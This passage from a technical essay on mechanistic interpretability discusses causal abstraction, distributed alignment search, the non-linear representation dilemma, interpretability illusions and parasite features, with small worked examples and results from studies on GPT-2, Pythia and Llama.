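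The other reason is that their definition concerns what a layer makes available, not what the rest of the network does with it. The network with hidden state (3*a*, *b*) outputs only *a*, but it stitches perfectly into the original because its hidden layer still contains *b*. To find out which available features a network uses, a researcher still has to examine or alter the steps after that layer.

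## The assumption of a linear format

To alter a feature inside a network, researchers need some idea of how the network represents it. Most current methods look for a direction or a subspace, which relies on the fourth linking assumption, that features have a linear format. Restricting the format matters because a search that allows every possible format can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

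### Units, subspaces and nonlinear codes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three hypotheses about how networks store information:

- The privileged bases hypothesis: units are special, and each feature has its own unit or set of units.
- The linear representation hypothesis: each feature occupies a linear subspace. A single unit is one such subspace, but most subspaces cut across many units.
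- The nonlinear representation hypothesis: features may take any form, including forms that no weighted sum can read.

The original two-feature network fits the first hypothesis, since each feature has its own unit. Rotating the hidden state (3*a*, *b*) by 45 degrees changes this. The two units now hold (3*a* − *b*)/√2 and (3*a* + *b*)/√2, and the output is the sign of the second number minus the first:

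| *a* | *b* | First unit | Second unit | Second minus first | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | −1.41 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2.83 | −1.41 | 1.41 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | −2.83 | −1.41 | −1 |

The rotated network computes the same function, and the distances between its hidden states are unchanged, but each unit now varies with both features. As the first unit's value rises from −2.83 to 2.83, *b* alternates between +1 and −1, so no threshold on this unit separates the two values of *b*. The same is true of the second unit. Rotating the axes back by 45 degrees recovers *b* along a single direction, because −0.71 times the first unit plus 0.71 times the second equals *b*.

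The product *ab* fits only the third hypothesis. The hidden state determines its value in both versions of the network, but no thresholded weighted sum of the hidden units gives its value.

### Testing an algorithm against a network

A probe would find the direction for *b* but wouldn't show that the network uses it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, because it compares how a network and an algorithm respond to matched interventions. Suppose τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates each intervention *i* on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted *i*,

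τ(result of running the network under *i*) = result of running the algorithm under ω(*i*).

So intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on a version of the same-or-different task from earlier, called hierarchical equality. Each input contains four objects, and each object is a list of four numbers. As before, the usual algorithm compares *B*₁ (whether the first pair matches) with *B*₂ (whether the second pair matches), and the answer is "true" if they are equal. To find out whether part of a layer plays the role of *B*₁, a researcher can use interchange interventions:

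1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Say that both pairs match in the base, while the first pair differs in the source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give *B*₁ its value from the source. *B*₁ is now 0 and *B*₂ is still 1, so the answer changes from "true" to "false".
3. Run the network on both inputs and save the hidden states in the chosen layer.
4. In the base state, replace the part that supposedly holds *B*₁ with the same part of the source state.
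5. Run the rest of the network from the altered state and compare its output with the algorithm's answer.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such trials in which the two answers agree.

The rotated two-feature network shows why the choice of part matters. The simplest algorithm for it has one variable, *b*, and outputs that variable. The four inputs give 16 possible pairs of base and source. Swapping either unit gives the algorithm's answer in only 8 pairs, and in another 4 the difference between the units is zero. Swapping the position along the diagonal direction gives it in all 16.

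Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, so Atticus Geiger and other researchers developed *distributed alignment search* to learn it. The method multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W* that can only rotate or reflect it, and assigns a fixed set of entries in *Wh* to each variable of the algorithm. It swaps those entries between base and source, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts *W*, but not the network, until the outputs match the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The final score comes from new pairs of inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained each alignment map on 1,280,000 such interventions and tested it on 10,000.

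Geiger and colleagues report that on the hierarchical equality task, the original search found no match between the algorithm's variables and sets of units, but rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal one.

### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function as the alignment map, not just a rotation. This freedom causes problems even in the two-feature network.

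A roundabout algorithm for that network's task first computes *P* = *ab*, then outputs *P* × *a*. Since *a*² = 1, this gives the correct output, *b*. The network itself never multiplies *a* by *b*. But an alignment map can keep the first number and reverse the sign of the second whenever the first is negative. This map turns (3*a*, *b*) into (3*a*, *ab*), and applying it again restores the original state.

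Swapping in the second entry from a source input with features *a*′ and *b*′ gives (3*a*, *a*′*b*′), which the map turns back into (3*a*, *aa*′*b*′). The network then outputs *aa*′*b*′, the same as the algorithm does when *P* comes from the source. The accuracy is 100%, although the multiplication takes place entirely in the alignment map.

No rotation can do this, because after a swap along one direction, the source affects the output only through a single weighted sum, and the output can switch at only one value of that sum. No single threshold on such a sum separates the inputs where *a* and *b* agree from those where they differ.

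Sutter and colleagues proved a general version. An alignment map that makes the algorithm match the network on every interchange intervention always exists under five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Strings of text and digital images qualify.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that clearly produces it.
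- The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The last assumption limits what "any algorithm" means, since the algorithm must solve the same task as the network.

The proof works because there are far more real numbers than inputs. The map can therefore give every naturally occurring hidden state a code in which each entry alone identifies the whole state. Whichever entry stands for *B*₁ then contains enough information to work out *B*₁ and everything else about the input.

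An interchange intervention mixes entries from different inputs, which usually produces a code that no single input would produce. The mixed code still identifies the inputs it came from, and so determines what the algorithm would output. Infinitely many hidden states make the network produce that output, because a small enough change to one such state doesn't change the output. The map translates the mixed code back to one of these states that isn't already in use. Repeating the construction layer by layer completes the proof.

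The map in this proof is essentially an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. It also needs activations of unlimited precision, which no computer has. The other assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost surely represent different inputs differently, and Nikolaou and colleagues' similar proof, described earlier, also covers trained transformers. Some language models may be unable to produce certain words in their vocabulary, which would violate the third assumption, but this seems to be rare in practice.

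### Alignments with networks that cannot do the task

The theorem doesn't show that training could find such a map. To test whether it could, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can run backwards exactly. They applied it to a network with three layers of 16 units that solved hierarchical equality almost perfectly.

With linear maps, the usual algorithm and one that computes only *B*₁ as a separate step both matched the first two layers much better than the third. Someone using linear maps might conclude that the equality variables are easy to locate in the earlier layers but not in the last. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

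A third algorithm copies the first object and does everything else in one step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The hidden states seemed to retain the necessary information, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs shared a hidden state. But in the third layer, the closest states with the same output were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for those with different outputs. The reversible network could exceed 99% on 1,000 training interventions but could not exceed 55% on the full training set, so it probably lacked the capacity to memorise so many fine distinctions.

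The most striking results came from untrained networks. With random weights, the three-layer network can't solve hierarchical equality, yet the most complex alignment map reached an accuracy of over 80%. During training, simpler maps gradually became as accurate.

The researchers then studied the Pythia language models on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The researchers intervened on half the dimensions of a middle layer in models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models ever learn the task.

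Nonlinear maps aligned untrained models of all four sizes perfectly with this algorithm. They also aligned the two small models after full training, though less accurately. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

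An untrained model that can't do the task isn't running an algorithm for it, so the alignment map must be supplying what the model lacks. A further test supports this. In the main experiment, the same names could appear in both the training and test sentences. When the researchers used different names in the two sets, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained one, nonlinear maps were still perfect and linear maps did reasonably well.

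These results lead to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another form, while unrestricted maps find variables that aren't there, and there is no accepted principle for choosing how complex a map to allow. The same problem arose in deciding how much capacity a probe should have. Switching from probes to interventions has not solved it, because the alignment map is also a trained model.

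Linear maps may also have learned part of the task themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on it. But they can still be used to distinguish some algorithms. In another experiment, the answer was true if *p* and *q* both held or if *q* and *r* both held. An algorithm can check those two combinations separately, or it can check *q* and combine the result with "*p* or *r*". Linear maps fitted the second algorithm better, and accuracy for the first fell towards 50% in later layers.

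### Putnam, Searle and the problem of triviality

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. On a simple account, the object's states must correspond to the states of a program and must follow one another in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this account makes the idea of computation trivial. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of distinct physical states. Since anyone can label the first as the program's first state, the second as its second, and so on, the rock counts as running the program.

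A common reply was to set stricter conditions on the correspondence between program and object. David Chalmers proposed that the program's state must have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the object, and that the parts must affect one another as the components do, even in situations that never arise. A rock under arbitrary labels fails this test because altering one part of it would not have the effects that the program specifies.

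Geiger and colleagues point out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger triviality argument because it still holds under these extra demands. The alignment map gives every variable its own part of the translated state, and interventions on those parts have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

They illustrate the worry with a small circuit for the same-or-different task. Its internal variable *D*₁ encodes whether the first pair matches, and its other variable, *D*₂, already holds the final answer. Neither encodes whether the second pair matches, but together they determine it, so a suitable translation turns the circuit into the usual algorithm with *B*₁ and *B*₂. The interventions become awkward, however, because changing *B*₁ while leaving *B*₂ alone means fixing the value of *D*₁ and also giving *D*₂ a new rule. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the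 algorithm, but it is hard to say why not if the translated interventions all work.

### Using prediction to choose between maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They think the network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, since someone with the right map could use any of them to control the network. But they deny that every implemented algorithm explains what the network does.

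If researchers only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network at one moment, there would arguably be little reason to prefer one working map between an algorithm and the network's internal states over another. In practice, they have seen only a sample of the system's behaviour, the task is often open-ended, and they want to predict how the system will respond to new inputs and perhaps to further training. An algorithm helps with these questions only if new inputs lead the network into the right internal states without anyone redesigning the map. This is unlikely if the map doesn't reflect how the network works.

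The roundabout algorithm for the two-feature network fails such a test. If the network computed *ab* in its hidden layer, retraining the output step alone should make it output *ab*. But the output step can only threshold a weighted sum, so this retraining can't succeed. The algorithm that uses *b* correctly predicts that reversing one output weight would make the network output −*b*.

The test with new names is a real example, since accuracy distinguished the trained language model from the untrained one only when the names were unfamiliar. There is also evidence that good alignments help predict behaviour. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, which located causal variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how language models would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant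 might give the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Roughly speaking, the models succeeded when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

I find this reply convincing as an account of what makes an explanation good, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing maps in advance. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to depend on the kind of system and task. They also stress that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn. This was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but researchers easily learned false alignments with untrained models. It is therefore essential to test a map on new inputs that differ from those used to learn it in ways that a memorised map couldn't handle.

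Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with a representation whose entries are already divided into blocks, one for each concept, and ask which changes to the representation preserve the causal abstractions built on those blocks. They prove that invertible changes within a block and reorderings of the entries always do, as long as the researcher keeps track of which entries belong to which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one of these abstractions.

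Their example resembles the roundabout algorithm. Suppose two binary variables *x*₁ and *x*₂ become *y*₁ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₂. Setting *x*₁ to 0 now means copying *y*₂ into *y*₁, so the value written depends on the rest of the state instead of being fixed. This gives a precise sense in which such a map is unnatural. But the result assumes that the blocks are already correct, and an alignment search is meant to find them.

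*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, and instead tests whether two models share an algorithm without naming it. The method generates variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. If two models share an algorithm, one model's variants should resemble the other model about as much as they resemble the model they came from.

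The researchers tested this on six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups. On indirect object identification, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. However, the method compares representations by how well one linearly predicts the other, so it still relies on a linear format.

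### Evidence on the formats that networks use

Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to locate causal variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and keeping track of which property belongs to which object. They knew of no pretrained language model with a causal variable in nonlinear form. This supports the assumption of a linear format less than it seems to, because most of these studies looked only for linear variables. A search with rotations can show that a linear format is enough for a particular variable, but if the search fails, we can't tell whether the variable is nonlinear or doesn't exist.

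The clearest nonlinear case comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Róbert Csordás and others trained some to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as an order of magnitude, so the same symbol at two positions had the same direction but a different magnitude. The researchers called these "onion" representations. Jiang's Mamba network, described earlier, may be another case, since it still solved the parity task after a deletion that left a linear probe's accuracy close to chance.

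Whether a format counts as nonlinear can also depend on which feature the researcher looks for. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello. They labelled each piece black or white, and found that nonlinear probes could read the state of the board much better than linear ones. Neel Nanda and others then found that linear probes worked well when they labelled pieces "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. If black and "mine" are +1, and white and "yours" are −1, then a piece's colour is the product of its "mine or yours" label and the current player's colour. This is the same kind of relation as *ab* in the two-feature network.

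Many of the results that look nonlinear in large language models concern the shapes that representations form. Joshua Engels and others found that models place the days of the week around a circle, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found numbers along a helix. These results count against the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each feature has one direction. On a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. But the circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can still isolate it for an intervention. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn count such cases as linear because they define linearity by whether features add and scale, not by how many dimensions they occupy.

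Even for simple features, a linear format is a matter of degree. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures how linear a format is by comparing a concept's direction in different contexts. If gender has a perfectly linear format, the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", and the cosine of the angle between them is 1.

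In the two-feature network, the direction for *b* is the same whether *a* is +1 or −1, so the score is 1. If we add a third unit that holds 0.5*ab*, the direction for *b* becomes (0, 1, 0.5) when *a* is +1 and (0, 1, −0.5) when *a* is −1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. A probe that uses the first direction outputs 1.25*b* when *a* is +1, the context it was trained in, but 0.75*b* when *a* is −1. The sign is still correct in every case, but less noise is needed to flip it when *a* is −1.

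Earlier theories predicted that training would eventually make such directions perfectly parallel. Yang and colleagues solved the equations for a simple two-layer linear network with two binary concepts and found that the final score is

(1 − √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)) / (1 + √(*ν*ₓ*ν*ᵧ)).

Here *ν*ₓ is the strength of the interaction between the two concepts in the inputs, divided by the strength of the concept itself, and *ν*ᵧ is the same ratio in the training targets. If either ratio is 0, the directions end up parallel, which happens with ordinary labels that encode each concept separately. If both ratios are 0.25, the final score is 0.6.

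Practical networks seldom reach a score of 1. In a convolutional network trained on images of coloured shapes, the score rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. According to the theory, one reason is that common nonlinear functions make the directions less parallel. In the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, ablating the nonlinearities raised the scores and helped linear probes generalise to new contexts.

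A linear format is a good first guess for a pretrained language model, with directions that are similar but not identical across contexts. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites a growing number of studies of more complex formats and recommends more expressive maps where simple ones fail. But it also finds that some linear alignments are spurious. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear format. Because the accuracy of linear maps tracked the language model's own performance, they share the intuition that these maps are more trustworthy, but they admit they can't justify it formally.

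### Computing on encrypted data

Computation does not require a simple format. Lampinen and colleagues make this point with *homomorphic encryption*, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. In 2009, the cryptographer Craig Gentry published the first scheme that allows any computation.

A simplified version of a later scheme, by Marten van Dijk and others, fits in a few lines. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit *m*, choose a random whole number *q* and a small random whole number *r*, and compute

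*c* = 101*q* + 2*r* + *m*.

Decrypting *c* means dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is even (0) or odd (1). The bit 1 becomes 714 when *q* = 7 and *r* = 3, and 409 when *q* = 4 and *r* = 2. Since one of these numbers is even and the other is odd, checking whether *c* itself is even or odd doesn't reveal the bit.

Someone without the key can still compute with them:

| Operation | Result | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted bit |
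|---|---|---|---|
| 714 + 409 | 1,123 | 12 | 0, which is 1 XOR 1 |
| 714 × 409 | 292,026 | 35 | 1, which is 1 AND 1 |

XOR and AND, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any logical circuit. The remainders grow with each operation, and decryption becomes unreliable once they would pass 101. Practical schemes use much larger numbers, and Gentry found a way to shrink the remainders again without revealing the data.

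Each step of a computation on encrypted data produces a new encrypted state, which decrypts to the state an ordinary computation would have reached at that step. The algorithm and all its intermediate variables are therefore present, but a linear probe would find none of the variables. The correct alignment map is the decryption function, which is highly nonlinear. A researcher who allowed only rotations would miss the algorithm, but allowing every invertible map could also match the system to many algorithms it does not implement.

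Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that it may be hard to tell from activity alone whether a system builds complex representations out of simpler parts, as a sentence is built out of words. An encrypted computation can combine parts systematically even though its states show no sign of them without the right nonlinear decoder. The right nonlinear decoder is also needed to reveal the structure in some codes that people regard as having no parts, such as an arbitrary code for each input.

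Ordinary training shows no sign of producing anything like encryption. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar computational demands may favour simpler formats in brains and artificial networks. A classifier's final layer can make only linear distinctions, so it couldn't do the decryption itself.

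## What a change under intervention shows

An unrestricted alignment search can match a network to almost any algorithm. Restricting the search to rotations prevents this, but does not guarantee that a successful intervention shows how the network normally works. That conclusion needs the fifth linking assumption, which fails even in the two-feature network, where one simple swap makes the unused feature *a* appear to control the answer.

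### A swap that gives an unused feature control

The hidden state is (3*a*, *b*), and the output is the sign of the second number. Suppose a researcher chooses the diagonal direction *d* = (1, 1)/√2 and copies the position along it from a source state *h*ₛ into a base state *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ((*h*ₛ − *h*)·*d*)*d*.

This amounts to taking the difference between the states in each unit, averaging the two differences, and adding the average to both units. The states (−3, −1) and (3, −1) differ only in *a*. The differences are 6 and 0, so the researcher adds 3 to both units of the base state, (−3, −1), and gets (0, 2). The output flips from −1 to +1, although the network normally outputs −1 for both inputs.

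The same thing happens whenever *a* is −1 in the base and +1 in the source:

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 2) | −1 | +1 |
| (−3, −1) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | −1 | +1 |
| (−3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | +1 | +1 |
| (−3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | +1 | +1 |

Reversing every sign gives the other four pairs whose *a* differs. In all eight pairs, the second number becomes 3*a*ₛ + (*b* + *b*ₛ)/2, where *a*ₛ and *b*ₛ are the source's values of *a* and *b*. The last term lies between −1 and 1, so the output always equals the source's *a*.

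The network has no connection from its first unit to its output, but the swap creates one by measuring a difference that comes mostly from the first unit and writing half of it into the second. Swapping the first unit alone never changes the output, and swapping the second alone has no effect if both inputs have the same *b*.

With the diagonal swap, *a* seems to meet both criteria for a representation that Lampinen and colleagues used in 2025: researchers can decode it, and intervening on it changes behaviour as expected. The algorithm "output *a*" gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs where *a* and *b* differ, which would alert a careful researcher. But if *a* and *b* are equal throughout the data, the algorithm matches the network with and without swaps.

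### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this kind of error an interpretability illusion. Their version combines two perpendicular directions. The state differs between the inputs along the *disconnected* direction, but this direction cannot affect the output. The *dormant* direction could affect the output, but the state hardly varies along it between the inputs. Patching along the sum of the two uses the variation in the disconnected direction to push the state along the dormant one.

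Their smallest example is a network that copies a number *x*. Its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries *x* to the output. Let *x* be 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit's value with its source value would give the same output, but this patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

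Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification, the earlier task of naming the person who receives something. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, the running total to which every part of a transformer adds its output. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little to the task.

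Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn one direction for name position in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much patching along each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
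|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them do not affect the MLP's output. Most of the effect of the learned MLP direction depended on these dimensions. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part. For that direction, the disconnected part is the part that three of the later heads cannot read.

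Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that such directions can arise from the layer's geometry, whether or not training gave the layer a role in the task.

They found a similar pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. A learned direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation instead.

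### The dispute over illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Inputs naturally cause a network's activity to vary in many directions, including some that the next step ignores, and the network need not keep its useful signals out of those directions. A faithful representation may therefore have a disconnected part.

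They also argued that removing the disconnected part is a poor test. In the copying network, both sides consider the third unit a sound representation of *x*. It splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the third unit from its value at *x* = 1 to its value at *x* = 5 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full increase.

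This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Scaling it up to length 1 restores the full effect, giving an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues wrote in a footnote that scaling would make the loss of effect even larger. But the illusory direction also passes the scaled test. The copying network has only one output number, so every remainder points along the output weights, and a patch along those weights transfers the entire output. Without scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, a larger share than the sound direction keeps. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though it may be more useful in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

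Wu and colleagues objected that, in the experiments on language models, the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task 91.6% of the time. They considered this a failure to find anything. A patch can remove half of a preference without changing any behaviour, for example by lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes almost half of the preference. Wu and colleagues also objected that each direction for facts came from a single pair of facts, so it may only produce the source's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

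The two groups agree about much of what GPT-2 does. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that patching the learned direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, compared with 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position.

Makelov and colleagues also admitted that they lacked a definition of a true explanation. Their results fit a different account, in which the MLP contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel. They thought this unlikely because nearly exact cancellation should be rare, and because their argument predicts such directions in every MLP between two communicating parts of a network. It would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. These reasons make their account more plausible in general, but they don't establish which account is correct for any one layer.

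### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the table for GPT-2, patching one direction of the MLP had a larger effect than patching the entire MLP activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that such results are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of interventions on language models, distributed alignment search has a median score two to three times that of patching the whole state.

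The effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state provably add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the two-feature network, the sum is exact for the second number, which determines the output. With base (−3, −1) and source (3, −1), the diagonal swap raises this number by 3, and a swap along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, lowers it by 3. Swapping the whole state changes it by 0, which is correct because the network gives both inputs the same answer.

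The excess comes largely from how researchers train the direction. They usually train it with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. On movie reviews, for example, this produced one direction in the last state of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input instead, which brought the effect in the last state close to that target across fourteen models.

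A large effect from a learned direction is therefore not evidence that the direction isolates a feature especially well. But a direction that has more effect than the whole activation isn't necessarily spurious. The residual direction in GPT-2 had more effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), and there are independent reasons to think that the model uses it.

### Parasite features

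Denis Sutter, Qing Yao, Sasha Boguraev and others describe a broader class of errors in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature joins a *discriminative direction*, which separates inputs by some property, to a *steering direction*, which controls some output. The network itself does not use the property to control that output.

Their first example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron to one layer that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. They then consider a direction halfway between this inert neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the activation's component along this halfway direction from "The woman next to the counter" to "The man next to the counter" can change the next word from "is" to "are", as if gender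 determined number. The inert neuron corresponds to the first unit of the two-feature network, and the verb direction to the second.

**Conditions for a parasite.** A linear alignment map can read along one direction, *r*, and write along another, *w*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*r*·(*h*ₛ − *h*))*w*.

A rotation forces *r* and *w* to be the same, which limits how strongly a difference in one property can push the output. Five quantities determine whether a parasite is possible:

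- *D*: along the discriminative direction, one class lies above *D* and the other below −*D*.
- *S*: along the steering direction, any state above *S* gives one output and any state below −*S* gives the other.
- *M*: the greatest distance of any natural state from zero along the steering direction.
- *g*: the smallest gap between a natural state and a steering threshold.
- *s*: the largest spread within a class along the discriminative direction.

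According to the theorem, a suitable linear map exists if the two directions are not parallel and

*g*/*s* > (*M* + *S*)/2*D*.

The push must be strong enough to flip the output when the classes differ, but small differences within a class must not flip it. For rotations, *D* must exceed *M* + *S*, and the spread within each class has a stricter limit.

In the two-feature network, *D* is about 3, *M* is 1, *S* can be close to 0 and *s* is 0, so a linear map works easily. The diagonal swap, which is a rotation, narrowly fails to meet the limit on spread. If two inputs have the same *a* but different *b*, the swap sets the second number to 0, which has no sign. A map that reads the first unit and writes along (1, 1/3) avoids this problem because it changes nothing when both inputs have the same *a*.

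The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary answers match the algorithm, since swaps within a class do not change those answers. The two-feature network meets this condition for "output *a*" only where *a* and *b* have the same value. The condition also fails for gender and verb number in English. The agreement experiment below therefore shows that a swap can control the verb, but not that the model matches the whole algorithm.

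In a test of verb agreement, the researchers trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences in Pythia-1B and tested them on 50 new pairs. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the rotated coordinates. The researchers swapped only one coordinate. Under these maps, gender strongly affected verb number in several layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a pure rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting a search to rotations does not reliably prevent this effect.

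Nobody would propose that gender determines verb number, so the gender feature is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second experiment tested a plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B correctly completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91. If the model stores the carry as a variable, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81.

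Rotations had failed to find this variable. The slightly more flexible map succeeded on held-out problems, with its best results at layer 20. Three checks suggest that it found a parasite:

- The researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by *n* instead of 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every *n* from 1 to 9, although ordinary addition has no use for such a rule.
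- They moved states to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For genuine number agreement in Pythia, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
- Deleting both dimensions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13.

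The first check is the most convincing, because the method produced nine false rules as readily as the hypothesised one. The deletion is weaker evidence, since other parts of the model may have compensated. Llama may still have a carry variable, stored in a nonlinear form or in another place.

A fourth test used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The adjectives should determine the sentiment, but with a learned map, the topic (food or entertainment) controlled it instead. This intervention multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37 on average, even with nouns and adjectives absent from training.

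Parasite features differ from the earlier illusion in several ways:

| | Illusion in Makelov and colleagues | Parasite feature |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that separates the inputs | Cannot affect the output | May have a real use elsewhere in the model |
| Direction that moves the output | Hardly varies on the task's inputs | May vary and have an effect in normal use |
| What the intervention links | A feature and a dormant route for the same feature | Two features that the model handles separately |

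In the diagonal swap, the first unit is disconnected and the second is in normal use. *Parasite Features* treats the earlier illusion as a special case of a wider class, parasites. Wu and colleagues' defence of disconnected directions does not cover the whole class, because a parasite may contain no disconnected part. The problem is that the map joins features that are independent in the model's own processing. *Parasite Features* doesn't fully define "independent", so labelling a borderline case still requires judgement.

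### Activity outside its normal range

The diagonal swap produced the state (0, 2), which no input to the two-feature network can produce. Interventions on language models often have the same problem. Satchel Grant and others showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that several common methods move activity away from its natural distribution.

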